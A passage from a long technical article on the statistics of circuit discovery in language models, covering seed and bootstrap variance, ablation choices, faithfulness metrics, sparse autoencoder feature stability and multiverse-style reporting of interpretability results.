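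*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) gives a reason to expect clusters in circuit research. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on subject-verb agreement, the task of choosing between singular and plural verbs. In GPT-2 Small, the templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. Circuits also differed between templates on the gift task and the later-year task. Wu and colleagues conclude that a circuit covering every wording of a task may be unattainable. That goes further than their data, which cover a limited set of templates, but the results are a good reason to test a circuit on templates that the search didn't use.

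### Seeds as units

A seed is the number that starts a program's random choices. Changing it can change a model's initial weights, the order of its training data or the random components in a control. If a researcher trains five models and tests each on 1,000 prompts, she has 5,000 scores, but her sample size for a claim about the training method is five because she has only five independent training runs.

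A sign-flip test shows how little five runs can establish. Suppose she compares two training methods on five seeds and calculates one difference per seed. If the methods are equally good, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative, which makes 2⁵ = 32 equally likely patterns of signs. Even if all five differences favour the same method, the one-sided p-value is

$$p = \frac{1}{2^5} = \frac{1}{32} \approx 0.031$$

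With five paired seeds, a one-sided sign test can't give a p-value below 1/32, or about 0.03, however large the differences are. A p-value below 0.01 requires at least seven seeds, and reaching the 0.001 that Bogdan recommends requires ten. Intervals based on five seeds are also wide, because the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of 1.96.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* trained five seeds per condition and points out that 0.031 is the smallest p-value its test can give with five seeds, so that readers don't mistake it for strong evidence. In one exploratory comparison, models trained against stricter checks did better on all five seeds, by 1.6 percentage points on average, yet leaving out a single seed could make the interval include zero.

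Circuit studies rarely use as many as five training seeds. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying models throughout training, notes that most circuit analyses examine a single model, often at a single checkpoint. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) is an exception. It studied how attention heads help a model work out the meaning of ambiguous words, and repeated its analysis on nine versions of Pythia-14M, a very small language model, trained on the same data with different seeds. The layers of the most important heads varied between versions. When a type of head emerges may be more consistent than where it does. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that heads which attend to the previous token emerged at roughly similar points in training in every Pythia-14M seed. A claim about a specific head, such as "head 9 in layer 9 does this",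 may therefore hold for only one trained model, while a claim about a type of head may hold more widely.

The result of a random control can depend on its seed. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) compared removing selected attention heads with removing random ones, using one random draw per condition. When it added eight more draws for each of its larger models, one surprisingly large effect in Pythia 1B proved to depend mostly on the draw. It recommends at least five seeds when a control has a large or unexpected effect, and considers one enough when the effect is small. But a small effect from a single draw can also be due to chance. If the control takes little compute, running several draws every time avoids having to decide after seeing the result whether more are needed.

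### Repeating the search on resampled data

Méloux and colleagues reran circuit discovery on GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version, using the gift task, the later-year task and subject-verb agreement. Their main search method, EAP-IG, estimates the effect of each connection from gradients, which is much faster than patching connections one at a time.

For eight combinations of model and task, they drew 100 bootstrap datasets and ran the full search on each. They measured the similarity of two circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one:

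$$J = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

Two circuits with 20 connections each that share 15 of them have an overlap of 15/25, or 0.6.

#### From noisy scores to different circuits

The exact effect of a connection varies a lot from prompt to prompt, as the first section described. Gradient-based estimates were noisier still, with a standard deviation that often exceeded the mean. Averaging over prompts removes much of this noise, but what remains can change which connections pass the cut-off and therefore which circuit is found. Suppose two connections have true scores of 0.10 and 0.09, and their estimates are independent, each with a standard error of 0.01. Their order will be reversed in about 24% of datasets, and a circuit with room for only one of them will then contain the wrong one.

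Méloux and colleagues also repeated the search on new datasets from the same generator and on paraphrased prompts. The average overlap was 0.561 under the bootstrap, 0.790 for new datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases. The paraphrase average excludes subject-verb agreement, so the table also compares the five combinations common to all three experiments. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

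| Change | Reported overlap | Overlap, five shared combinations | Circuit error, same five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 0.43 | 38% |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.75 | 16% |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 0.80 | 15% |

Under the bootstrap, GPT-2 Small had an overlap of 0.67 on the gift task, and the two Llama models had 0.39 and 0.34. Méloux and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models have less stable circuits, though GPT-2 and Llama differ in more than size. Instruction training made little difference overall.

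#### Changes of method

Changing the search settings could replace most of a circuit even when the data stayed fixed. In GPT-2 Small, one variant of the method found a gift-task circuit with 5 connections, while the typical circuit had 20. The two shared only one connection (an overlap of 0.042), yet they disagreed with the full model on nearly the same share of prompts, 10% and 11%. In the instruction-trained Llama, two circuits for the later-year task had 10 and 28 connections and shared only three, but both had an error of about 20%.

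Some of these low overlaps are inevitable, because circuits of 10 and 28 connections can't have an overlap above 0.36. Others involve circuits that reproduce the model's answers poorly. On the gift task, the circuits in the instruction-trained Llama gave a different answer from the model on at least 69% of prompts, so their disagreement with one another is little evidence about the model's mechanism.

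The type of corruption also mattered. When Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the word embeddings, the circuits in GPT-2 Small changed with the amount of noise. Their overlap varied most at an intermediate noise level.

#### The 0.8 bar

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report the average overlap from at least 100 bootstrap resamples. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, and stress that the field needs to discuss the threshold. Two circuits with 20 connections each would have to share at least 18 to reach 0.8.

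Of their eight combinations, only GPT-2 Small on subject-verb agreement passes, with a perfect overlap of 1.00. But its circuits had just one connection under most settings, so they had little room to differ. Without this combination, the average bootstrap overlap falls from 0.56 to 0.50.

A fixed bar also ignores the overlap that chance would produce. If two circuits each contain a random fraction $f$ of a model's connections, their expected overlap is about

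$$\frac{f}{2-f}$$

Two random circuits that each contain 5% of the connections have an expected Jaccard overlap of 0.026, but at 90% of the connections the expected overlap is 0.82, which would pass the threshold. An overlap is therefore hard to interpret without the circuit's size and a random baseline.

#### Low overlap with stable effects

The overlap counts every connection equally, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit could have a stable core while its less important connections keep changing. *CircuitSteer* (2026), for example, finds circuits of autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B and uses them to build steering directions. Between two draws of example prompts, the connections overlapped by only 0.58 to 0.77, depending on the task. The steering directions still had a cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.97, where 1 means identical directions, and their effects on behaviour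 were close. Each direction averages over many features, so replacing a few connections hardly changes it. Two draws are too few to measure stability well, but they show that low overlap need not mean an unstable effect.

Other searches have found much more stable circuits. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* repeated its search with three seeds and different subsets of the discovery data, and the overlap between circuits was 0.8 to 1.0. *Induction Meets Biology* kept components that appeared in at least four of five circuits found with different seeds. In its two protein models, 83% and 82% of the attention heads that appeared in any circuit met this threshold, but only 36% and 18% of the neurons did. Results about larger components thus seem easier to reproduce.

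*Certified Circuits* (2026), which studies image models, reports an average overlap of 0.973 across 40 seeds. Its method combines circuits from 1,000 randomly thinned versions of a dataset, and the seeds control the thinning. The high overlap shows that 1,000 versions are enough for a repeatable calculation, but a newly collected set of images might still lead to a different circuit.

### Duplicates in the resamples

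A bootstrap dataset contains about 63% of the original prompts, because each prompt has a $(1 - 1/n)^n$, or about 37%, chance of never being drawn. Duplicates fill the remaining places. They do no harm when computing an average, but they can distort the results of procedures that select variables or split the data.

*Cheap subsampling bootstrap confidence intervals with applications to longitudinal causal inference* (2025) demonstrates this with two prediction models, one of which matched the process that generated the data. In cross-validation on a bootstrap sample, the correct model had an AUROC of 0.569 and a flexible competitor had 0.648. The competitor appeared better because copies of the same observation were in both the training and test data. Drawing smaller samples without replacement prevents this.

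Statisticians have used the bootstrap to check the stability of variable selection since the 1980s, though some prefer subsampling, according to *State-of-the-art in selection of variables and functional forms in multivariable analysis* (2019). It also warns against keeping variables just because most resamples select them, since the choice of one variable may depend on another. Circuits could have the same problem. If two heads can stand in for each other, each might appear in only half the circuits, and a rule that keeps only heads appearing in at least 60% of circuits would discard both.

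Subsampling doesn't remove every bias. *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals* (2025) tested the lasso, a method that selects variables by shrinking weak effects to zero, in simulations. The share of bootstrap resamples that selected a variable was a biased estimate of how often the original procedure would select it, and using subsamples instead left the bias largely unchanged.

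EAP-IG averages its scores over prompts and doesn't split the data, so a duplicate only gives a prompt more weight. The average scores from two bootstrap datasets should therefore differ by about as much as those from two new datasets of the same size. If the bootstrap overlap reflected sampling uncertainty alone, new datasets should have had a similarly low overlap, but on the shared combinations the overlap was 0.43 under the bootstrap and 0.75 with new datasets. Circuit error also differed for the base Llama model on the gift task, at 66% under the bootstrap and 15% with new datasets. Duplicates are unlikely to account for this gap, so the experiments may have differed in other ways. Yet on the later-year task, where the errors were similar (21% and 24%), the overlap was still 0.42 under the bootstrap and 0.74 with new datasets.

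The figure of 0.561 is therefore best read as the sensitivity of the search to one kind of change in the data, not as the chance that a connection would appear again in a new study.

Splitting the data in half and running the search on each half avoids duplicates. *Extensions of stability selection using subsamples of observations and covariates* (2014) describes an established version that repeats the split many times. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports an overlap of 0.580 between circuits from separate halves of the same data. The bootstrap is therefore not the only cause of low overlap, although a search on half the data is bound to be noisier than one on all of it.

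The 0.580 overlap between two halves of one variant is also a useful baseline for comparing different variants of a task. The same paper made such comparisons, for example between circuits for gift-task prompts with two people and with three. When both circuits worked on both variants, their median overlap was 0.54. This is only slightly below the baseline, so it is weak evidence that the model uses different mechanisms for the two variants.

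A better search method can reduce some of the instability. EAP-IG moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in $K$ steps. It multiplies the average gradient along the way by the total change in an activation $a$. Wu and colleagues propose CEAP, which multiplies each gradient $g_k$ by the change in the activation during that step:

$$\text{EAP-IG: } \frac{a_K - a_0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k \qquad\qquad \text{CEAP: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1} - a_k)$$

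This matters when an activation changes quickly in some steps and slowly in others. Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts without replacement from about 10,000 and compared the circuits found with each set. Across four models and three tasks, CEAP's circuits overlapped between sets about as much as EAP-IG's or more, and were similarly faithful.

### Noise floors

The noise floor in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, which the previous section introduced, comes from four steps:

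1. Draw two bootstrap samples from the 200 test prompts.
2. Calculate the same circuit's faithfulness on each.
3. Record the absolute difference and repeat 2,000 times.
4. Take the 95th percentile of the differences.

The median floor was 5.6 percentage points, and most were between 1 and 22 points. Floors were lowest for arithmetic, at 1.3 to 3.1 points, and ranged from 3.1 to 9.6 points for the gift task in GPT-2 Small. One circuit had a floor of about 122 points because the model scored almost the same with everything ablated as it did normally, which made the denominator of faithfulness close to zero. The study excluded the comparison that used this circuit.

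For an average of independent scores, the floor is roughly

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The result is 0.07 on the evaluator's first 100 prompts. Another evaluator could test the same circuit on 100 new prompts and get 0.81, even if neither made a mistake.

The study counted a circuit as failing to transfer from one task variant to another only if it fell short of the second variant's own circuit by more than the larger of the two variants' floors. Under this rule, circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs of variants, in one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. Some failures were clear, such as a shortfall of 53.8 points against a floor of 5.8, while others were marginal, such as 5.9 against 5.3.

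This rule may be too strict. Both circuits are tested on the same prompts, so resampling their difference directly would cancel the variation they share and could detect smaller shortfalls. The rule may also be too lenient, because the floor holds each circuit fixed and so omits variation from the search. Even a circuit found on a second sample of the same variant might fall short by more than the floor. Testing such circuits would show how many of the failures come from the change of variant.

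### Faithfulness on individual prompts

A circuit can have an extreme score on a single prompt without being a bad circuit. Wu and colleagues define *unfaithfulness* as the distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1, so 0 is best. On one subject-verb prompt, unfaithfulness was about 0.27 when the circuit had 31 connections and rose to around 80 as they added more. To keep other prompts from influencing the result, they also searched for a separate circuit on each prompt, and still found wide variation.

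As with recovery, the main reason is a small denominator, which here is the full model's response to the change from corrupted to clean prompt. Two invented prompts show the effect:

| Prompt | Full model's response | Circuit's response | Unfaithfulness | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.21 | 20 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.30 |

The circuit looks far worse on prompt A, although it is closer to the model there. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, where prompts with a weak response tended to have high unfaithfulness but a small absolute gap.

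Division by a small number explains only part of the effect. When the model's response is weak, the important connections contribute much less than usual, while the many minor ones contribute only slightly less, so a circuit of fixed size covers a smaller share of the total. The connections it omits therefore do matter more on such prompts, even if none is important by itself.

One prompt like A can dominate an average of ratios. If 99 prompts have a recovery of 0.87 and one has 21, the mean is 1.07. Bootstrap samples that miss the extreme prompt have a mean of 0.87, and those that draw it twice have a mean of 1.27. The evaluator avoids this by clipping recovery at 1, but then a recovery of 21 counts as a perfect score. Dividing the total restored by the total gap avoids both problems, though it changes the estimand. When she reads her worst prompts, she should look at the absolute gap as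 well as the ratio.

### Sparse autoencoder features across seeds

Sparse autoencoders raise a similar problem because their features depend on the seed used to train them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, but with different starting weights. They matched the features one to one and counted two matched features as shared if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder, which detects features, and the decoder, which rebuilds the activations.

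Autoencoders trained with different seeds shared only 42% of their features on Pythia-160M, and 30% on Llama 3 8B, where the autoencoders were larger. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical Pythia autoencoder appeared in none of the other eight. Many unmatched features still had good explanations, so an interpretable feature may not reappear in another training run.

How consistently an autoencoder learns the same features when retrained depends a lot on its size. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) retrained a tiny autoencoder five times and matched almost all of its features across runs. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared three sizes and found far fewer matches in the largest.

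| Study | Features in the autoencoder | Matched across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* | 15 | 93.3% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 512 | 91.8% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 4,096 | 87.0% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 32,768 | 54.5% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% |

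The studies used different models and matching rules, so only the general trend is comparable. The type of autoencoder also affects overlap. Paulo and Belrose found more of it with an older design than with TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active.

A single average hides large differences between features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For each feature in one autoencoder, they calculated the share of the other 95 that contained a close match. The average was about 0.75, but most features reappeared either in almost every run or in almost none.

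Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction of activations and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio that roughly offset how rarely unstable features are active. Unstable features more often responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. As a group, however, they covered much the same region of activation space in every run, and each autoencoder divided that region differently. A claim about the region may therefore be reproducible even if a claim about one feature within it is not.

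If a safety argument relies on a particular feature, its developers can retrain the autoencoder and report how often the feature reappears. Five retrainings give only a rough estimate. A feature found in all five could still have a true reappearance rate as low as 55%, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. Ruling out a rate below 90% with the same 95% confidence would require the feature to reappear in all 29 of 29 retrainings.

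## Differences caused by the analyst's choices

Suppose two evaluators test the same circuit on the same prompts. One replaces everything outside the circuit with average activations and finds a faithfulness of 0.87. The other uses activations from a different prompt and finds 0.79. Neither has made a mistake, and testing more prompts won't remove the difference, because each estimate will converge on its own value. Resampling doesn't capture the difference either, because it repeats the same analysis every time. Earlier sections gave two examples of this problem. Changing the search settings replaced most of a circuit for Méloux and colleagues, and changing the swap probability changed Asiaee's fidelity scores.

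### Six choices in an ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, gave an early demonstration of how much such choices matter. They identified six that a researcher makes when using ablation to test a circuit:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | Layers, attention heads, neurons or autoencoder features |
| What to ablate | Whole components, single connections, or complete paths from input to output |
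| Replacement value | Zero, noise, an average, or the value from another prompt |
| Positions in the text | All of them, or only specific ones |
| Direction | Destroy the signal in a clean run, or restore it in a corrupted run |
| Target | The circuit, or everything outside it |

A review of seven earlier studies found that no two had made the same six choices. Researchers still differ in how they replace activations. In their main experiments, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) sets them to zero, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses averages, and *Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses values from a corrupted prompt. When *Circuit Condensation* switched to averages as a check, two of its circuits for the docstring task fell to zero accuracy, while a third still scored 0.92.

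The replacement value determines which information the ablation removes. Zero ablation removes everything a component contributes, while mean ablation (using an average) and resample ablation (using another prompt's value) remove only what varies between prompts. Every prompt in the gift task calls for a name, so mean ablation leaves that information in place and tests whether the circuit picks the right name. Zero ablation also tests whether the circuit predicts that a name should come next.

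Miller and colleagues show how the choice of ablation affects results in a tiny model compiled from a known program, which calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. The circuit needs this connection under zero ablation but not under resample ablation. An earlier study tested search methods based on resampling using the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer, so the methods appeared to make errors. When Miller and colleagues used the resampling circuit instead and made every method ablate connections, all three methods recovered that circuit perfectly.

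### The order of averaging

The order of averaging, which the first section introduced for recovery, can also change a faithfulness score. Here are three invented prompts:

| Prompt | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 4.0 | 80% |
| B | 4.5 | 3.6 | 80% |
| C | 0.5 | 1.1 | 220% |

The *ratio of averages* divides the circuit's total by the model's, which gives 8.7/10, or 87%. The *average of ratios* is (80% + 80% + 220%)/3, or 127%. With $f_i$ as the circuit's logit difference on prompt $i$ and $m_i$ as the model's, the two formulas are

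$$\frac{\sum_i f_i}{\sum_i m_i} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{f_i}{m_i}$$

The ratio of averages weights each prompt by the model's logit difference, so prompt C counts for only 5% of the result, compared with a third in the average of ratios. The ratio of averages can hide poor performance on prompts where the model has only a slight preference.

Wang and colleagues calculated their 87% as a ratio of averages. When a reviewer pointed out that the order of averaging and dividing mattered, they replied that it didn't because averaging is linear. Linearity makes the order irrelevant for differences, but not for ratios.

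### Other versions of the 87% figure

Miller and colleagues retested the gift-task circuit with several changes to the original method:

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Rises to nearly 150% |
| Use another prompt's values instead of averages | Falls |
| Ablate at every position in the text | Falls |
| Take the average of ratios | Rises substantially |
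| Calculate the average activations from more prompts | Rises steadily |
| Test only prompts in which the repeated name comes first | Higher than when it comes second |

The nearly 150% figure comes from the LessWrong post that accompanied the paper, also called *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. At that score, the isolated circuit gives the right name a much larger advantage than the full model does, so this is a worse match to the model than 87%. The test that produced it may be fairer, though, because Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but ablated only the heads outside it. This left extra connections between the heads inside it, so they tested a larger circuit than the one they proposed.

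Makou and colleagues found that the same shortcut can inflate accuracy by up to 85 percentage points in circuits for copying. Variengien, who helped discover the gift-task circuit, similarly says the circuit gave different results on a stricter test because resampling does more damage than using averages and because the test selected paths instead of whole heads.

Miller and colleagues could reproduce the 87% only by averaging activations over about four prompts, although the number of prompts should be a minor detail. They suspect that averages over so few prompts are noisy and push the model towards particular wrong names.

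Some ablations also push the score in a predictable direction. A circuit in Pythia-2.8B recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When Miller and colleagues switched from mean to resample ablation, the circuit's accuracy fell to zero, below the 33% expected from guessing. The replacement values always came from an athlete in a different sport, so they supplied a wrong answer instead of just removing the right one.

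### Thousands of combinations

*Explanation Multiplicity* varied seven choices on the gift task in GPT-2 Small: the search method, ablation, type of corruption, metric, size threshold, prompt wording and the seed used to draw prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. The plan contained 18,480 combinations of these choices, called *specifications*. One search method crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of those, no circuit met the threshold rule. The other 7,561 produced a circuit.

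The average overlap between two of these circuits, measured by the Jaccard index, was 0.140. The median pair shared only 4% of its connections, and about 1% of pairs had an overlap above 0.8, the threshold Méloux and colleagues suggest for a stable circuit. The average is still far above chance, since two random circuits with 200 connections each would have an expected overlap of about 0.003.

A fixed program then converted each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU AI Act. The statement gave the part of the model that mattered most (early, middle or late layers) and the circuit's size class. The study had set its decision rules before the main run:

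| Question | Rule | Result (95% interval) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much do circuits overlap? | Report without a test | 0.140 (0.138 to 0.142) | Low overlap |
| Do statements often differ? | Over 20% of pairs, with the whole interval above 20% | 73.2% (72.5% to 73.8%) | Confirmed |
| Are real circuits indistinguishable from random ones? | Intervals overlap | 73.2% against 67.7%, with no overlap | Rejected |
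| Do statements differ more than the circuits' behaviour? | Gap of more than 10 points | 33.4 points (33.0 to 33.9) | Supported |

Even the most lenient rule allowed a company to file a statement only if at least 80% of specifications agreed on it. The most common statement, supported by 41% of specifications, attributed the behaviour to early layers. The second most common, supported by 28%, attributed it to late layers. As a loose comparison, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) found that 74% of reanalyses reached the original study's conclusion.

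Circuit size complicates all three tests. Size is a result of the analysis, not one of the seven choices, and it varied from 10 to 10,000 connections. With size held fixed and removed from the statement, 27.1% of pairs still differed (25.5% to 28.6%), which passes the 20% rule by a much smaller margin. Real circuits also became more consistent than random ones, as an earlier section described. The gap between statements and behaviour fell below 10 points at six of the ten sizes and was negative at five of those.

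The mix of specifications was also uneven because the threshold rule discarded 78% of those that used one metric and only 0.3% of those that used another. As a result, the second metric accounts for 52% of the circuits instead of the planned 25%. A different rule could have given different percentages.

No single choice explains the disagreement. Using the same metric reduced the share of differing pairs from 73.2% to 59.4%, while standardising any other choice left it above 70%. The ablation and the type of corruption affected circuit size most, but standardising either had little effect on the statements.

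### Narrow intervals and wide disagreement

The interval for average overlap is only 0.004 wide, but the middle half of all pairs ranges from 0.002 to 0.21. The interval shows how precisely the study estimates the average over its specifications, while the range shows how much individual pairs differ and wouldn't shrink if more specifications were added. The standard error and standard deviation in the first section differ in the same way.

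The study calculated its intervals by resampling the 7,561 specifications rather than pairs, because pairs that share a specification are not independent. With so many specifications, the average barely changes between resamples. However, the specifications were chosen by hand rather than sampled at random from all reasonable analyses, so the intervals apply only to those specifications. *Explanation Multiplicity* acknowledges this limit and notes that its software lacked at least one reasonable type of ablation.

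The percentages are not probabilities either, so the 41% for early layers doesn't mean a 41% chance that early layers matter most. That figure depends partly on how many specifications of each kind the study included. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, warn that in *multiverse analysis*, which runs a study under every reasonable combination of choices, the most frequent result is no more likely than any other to be correct.

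### When faithfulness favours the worse circuit

Researchers use faithfulness to choose between circuits, so it matters whether the better circuit gets the higher score. In the comparison of circuit pairs described earlier, Geng and colleagues judged a circuit's quality by how often it gave the full model's answer on 100 new prompts. For the later-year task, they instead counted how often it gave a later year. To measure quality, they always used resample ablation outside the circuit, even when they changed the ablation used to measure faithfulness.

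The measure gave sensible results. Known circuits in ten specially constructed models scored 97% to 100%, and the published gift-task circuit scored 99%. Scores generally fell as Geng and colleagues replaced more of a known circuit's components with other components.

The earlier section gave only the range of error rates under resample ablation, for four tasks in models with ordinary training. The table breaks that range down by search method and adds mean and zero ablation. Each error rate is the share of circuit pairs, both found by the same method, in which the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on the new prompts.

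| Search method | Resample ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP (estimates effects from gradients) | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG (averages gradients over several steps) | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC (removes connections one at a time) | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP (learns which connections to keep) | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

Choosing at random would be wrong at most half the time, so some of these scores are little better than chance. Resampling looks best, but the quality test also used resampling, which gives that method an advantage.

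Many of the errors under resampling were small. The circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse by an average of 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points, or about one or two prompts in 100. Noise could explain many of these errors, but it can't explain the largest ones. When Geng and colleagues made their own variants of the later-year circuit, zero ablation gave the higher score to the worse variant in 53% of pairs, with an average error of 26 points.

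Checking several metrics offers limited protection against picking the worse circuit. Geng and colleagues also scored the circuits by logit difference and by probability difference. In 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons between discovered circuits, the worse circuit scored better on all three metrics.

### Precision and identification

A precise estimate can therefore be an estimate of the wrong quantity. Let $\theta_s$ be a circuit's true average under the analyst's specification, and $\theta^*$ its true average under the specification that the decision calls for. The error in an estimate $\hat{r}$ has two parts:

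$$\hat{r} - \theta^* = (\hat{r} - \theta_s) + (\theta_s - \theta^*)$$

More prompts reduce the sampling error but not the difference caused by the choice of method. Suppose the evaluator's method has a true average of 0.87, but the method that matters for her decision has a true average of 0.84. With 100 prompts, her 95% interval contains 0.84 about 78% of the time. With 1,000 prompts it does so 3% of the time, and with 10,000 almost never. The extra data makes her more confident in passing a circuit that shouldn't pass.

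Estimating the right quantity still may not identify the mechanism. Statisticians call something *identifiable* if unlimited data would rule out every answer but one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tests whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable. In small models where every candidate could be checked, several circuits met the usual criteria, as did several accounts of what a circuit computes.

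This can happen when a model has redundant mechanisms, such as two separate routes that are each enough to copy the right name. A circuit containing only one route has a recovery of 1, whichever route it is. Testing a million prompts would confirm both scores without showing that the model uses both routes. To find that out, a researcher would have to disable each route separately and then both together.

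Different circuits may also be versions of one mechanism, as Makou and colleagues found for copying. *Explanation Multiplicity* checked whether this could explain its own results. Any two of its circuits both got a prompt right or both got it wrong about 60% of the time, but almost all of that agreement was what chance would produce given their accuracy (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the circuits were not interchangeable. But a third of them had only 10 connections, and accuracy at the smallest sizes was about 51%. Circuits this small are weak evidence of rival mechanisms because they barely do the task.

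### Choices that change the question

Some of this disagreement may be harmless, because different specifications can answer different questions. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, sort analysts' choices into three groups. In the first, the options are equivalent, so the choice is arbitrary. In the second, one option is better or the options measure different effects. In the third, nobody yet knows whether the options are equivalent. They argue that only equivalent options belong in a single summary, and that uncertain ones call for openly exploratory work. Otherwise, poor analyses can outnumber good ones. If a study has five choices with two options each, and only one option is right each time, one of its 32 specifications (3%) is sound.

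Linde and colleagues describe a political science study that used 3.6 billion specifications and appeared to show that the field's findings were fragile. The sociologist Katrin Auspurg objected that many of the specifications were unjustified, and the results became more stable when most of those were removed.

A reader of the LessWrong post made the same point about circuits, saying that a clear enough question determines the right ablation. Zero ablation suits asking what it takes to produce the behaviour from scratch, while mean or resample ablation suits asking what the circuit does in a typical context. The post's author agreed and said this was what the paper meant by "the ablation determines the task".

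The reply is right about several of the choices above. Zero and mean ablation test different abilities, and a circuit made of connections should be tested by ablating connections. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, the sufficiency metric measures whether the circuit is enough on its own, while comprehensiveness measures how much the model loses without it. The 73.2% therefore combines different answers to the same question with answers to different questions. But 59.4% of pairs still differed when the metric was the same, and it is often unclear whether mean or resample ablation suits a question better.

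Readers may also not notice that the question has changed. In *Many analyses*, tpmorris discusses a similar case, in which teams given the same vague question estimated different things. He agrees with critics that this is not really disagreement about analysis, but reports that Sabine Hoffmann would compare any results that lead to the same headline. Hoffmann's standard fits circuit research well, because a paper's summary usually gives a figure such as "87% faithful" without naming the ablation.

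### One specification, the range or the worst case

Suppose the evaluator tests her circuit on 1,000 prompts with three ablations, and finds an average of 0.87 with mean ablation, 0.79 with resampling and 0.60 with zeros. Her verdict depends on what she reports:

| Report | Result | Verdict at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ablation only | 0.87 (0.855 to 0.885) | Pass |
| Range for mean and resample ablation | 0.79 to 0.87 | Depends on the ablation |
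| Worst of those two | 0.79 (0.775 to 0.805) | Fail |
| Worst of all three | 0.60 (0.585 to 0.615) | Fail |

Reporting one specification gives a clear estimand and an interval that is easy to interpret. Katrin Auspurg favours a version of this approach, arguing that "a few thoughtful models" test robustness better than billions of regressions (LMU Munich, *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg*, 2025). But a researcher could try all three ablations and then find reasons to prefer the one that passed, so the evaluator should choose the ablation and explain her choice before she sees any scores.

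The full range makes this kind of selection visible. But it can only widen as researchers add specifications, so one bad analysis can make a solid result look fragile. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) therefore requires every specification to estimate the same quantity, or at least comparable ones. Under this rule, the evaluator would leave out zero ablation if she only wants to know how the circuit picks between names. She should also say which ablation produced which score, since a range of 0.79 to 0.87 alone doesn't show why the scores differ. Li and colleagues, whose search for attention heads was discussed earlier, did this by scoring the same heads under removal and under patching in both directions.

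Analysts can also report only the parts of a circuit that survive every specification. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) varied the cut-offs for keeping components and connections, and kept only the connections that passed all of them. The resulting circuits were about 40 times smaller than the set combining the circuits from every cut-off. In a test on 20 prompts, patching their components had 57% of the effect of patching every component in the combined set, compared with 20% for random components. This guards against arbitrary cut-offs, but Parekh did not vary the other choices and notes that the results apply only to the cut-offs tested.

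For a safety decision, the most cautious option is to report the circuit's worst result across all relevant ablations, because a pass then doesn't depend on the evaluator having picked the right one. This is only useful if each ablation is a fair test, since an ablation that disrupts the whole model could make any circuit fail. It also doesn't replace checking the worst prompts, which Miller and colleagues recommend alongside the average. In their tests, the gift-task circuit did well on average but matched the model poorly on many individual prompts.

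The evaluator doesn't need a Bonferroni correction if she requires the circuit to pass under every ablation. If its true average is below 0.85 under any one of them, it can pass that test only by luck, which happens at most 2.5% of the time. However, requiring every pass also makes good circuits pass less often. With 100 prompts, a circuit with a true average of 0.90 passes a single test 52% of the time, but would pass two independent tests only 27% of the time. Using the same prompts for both ablations should reduce this loss, because the two scores will tend to rise and fall together.

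## Equivalence and non-inferiority tests

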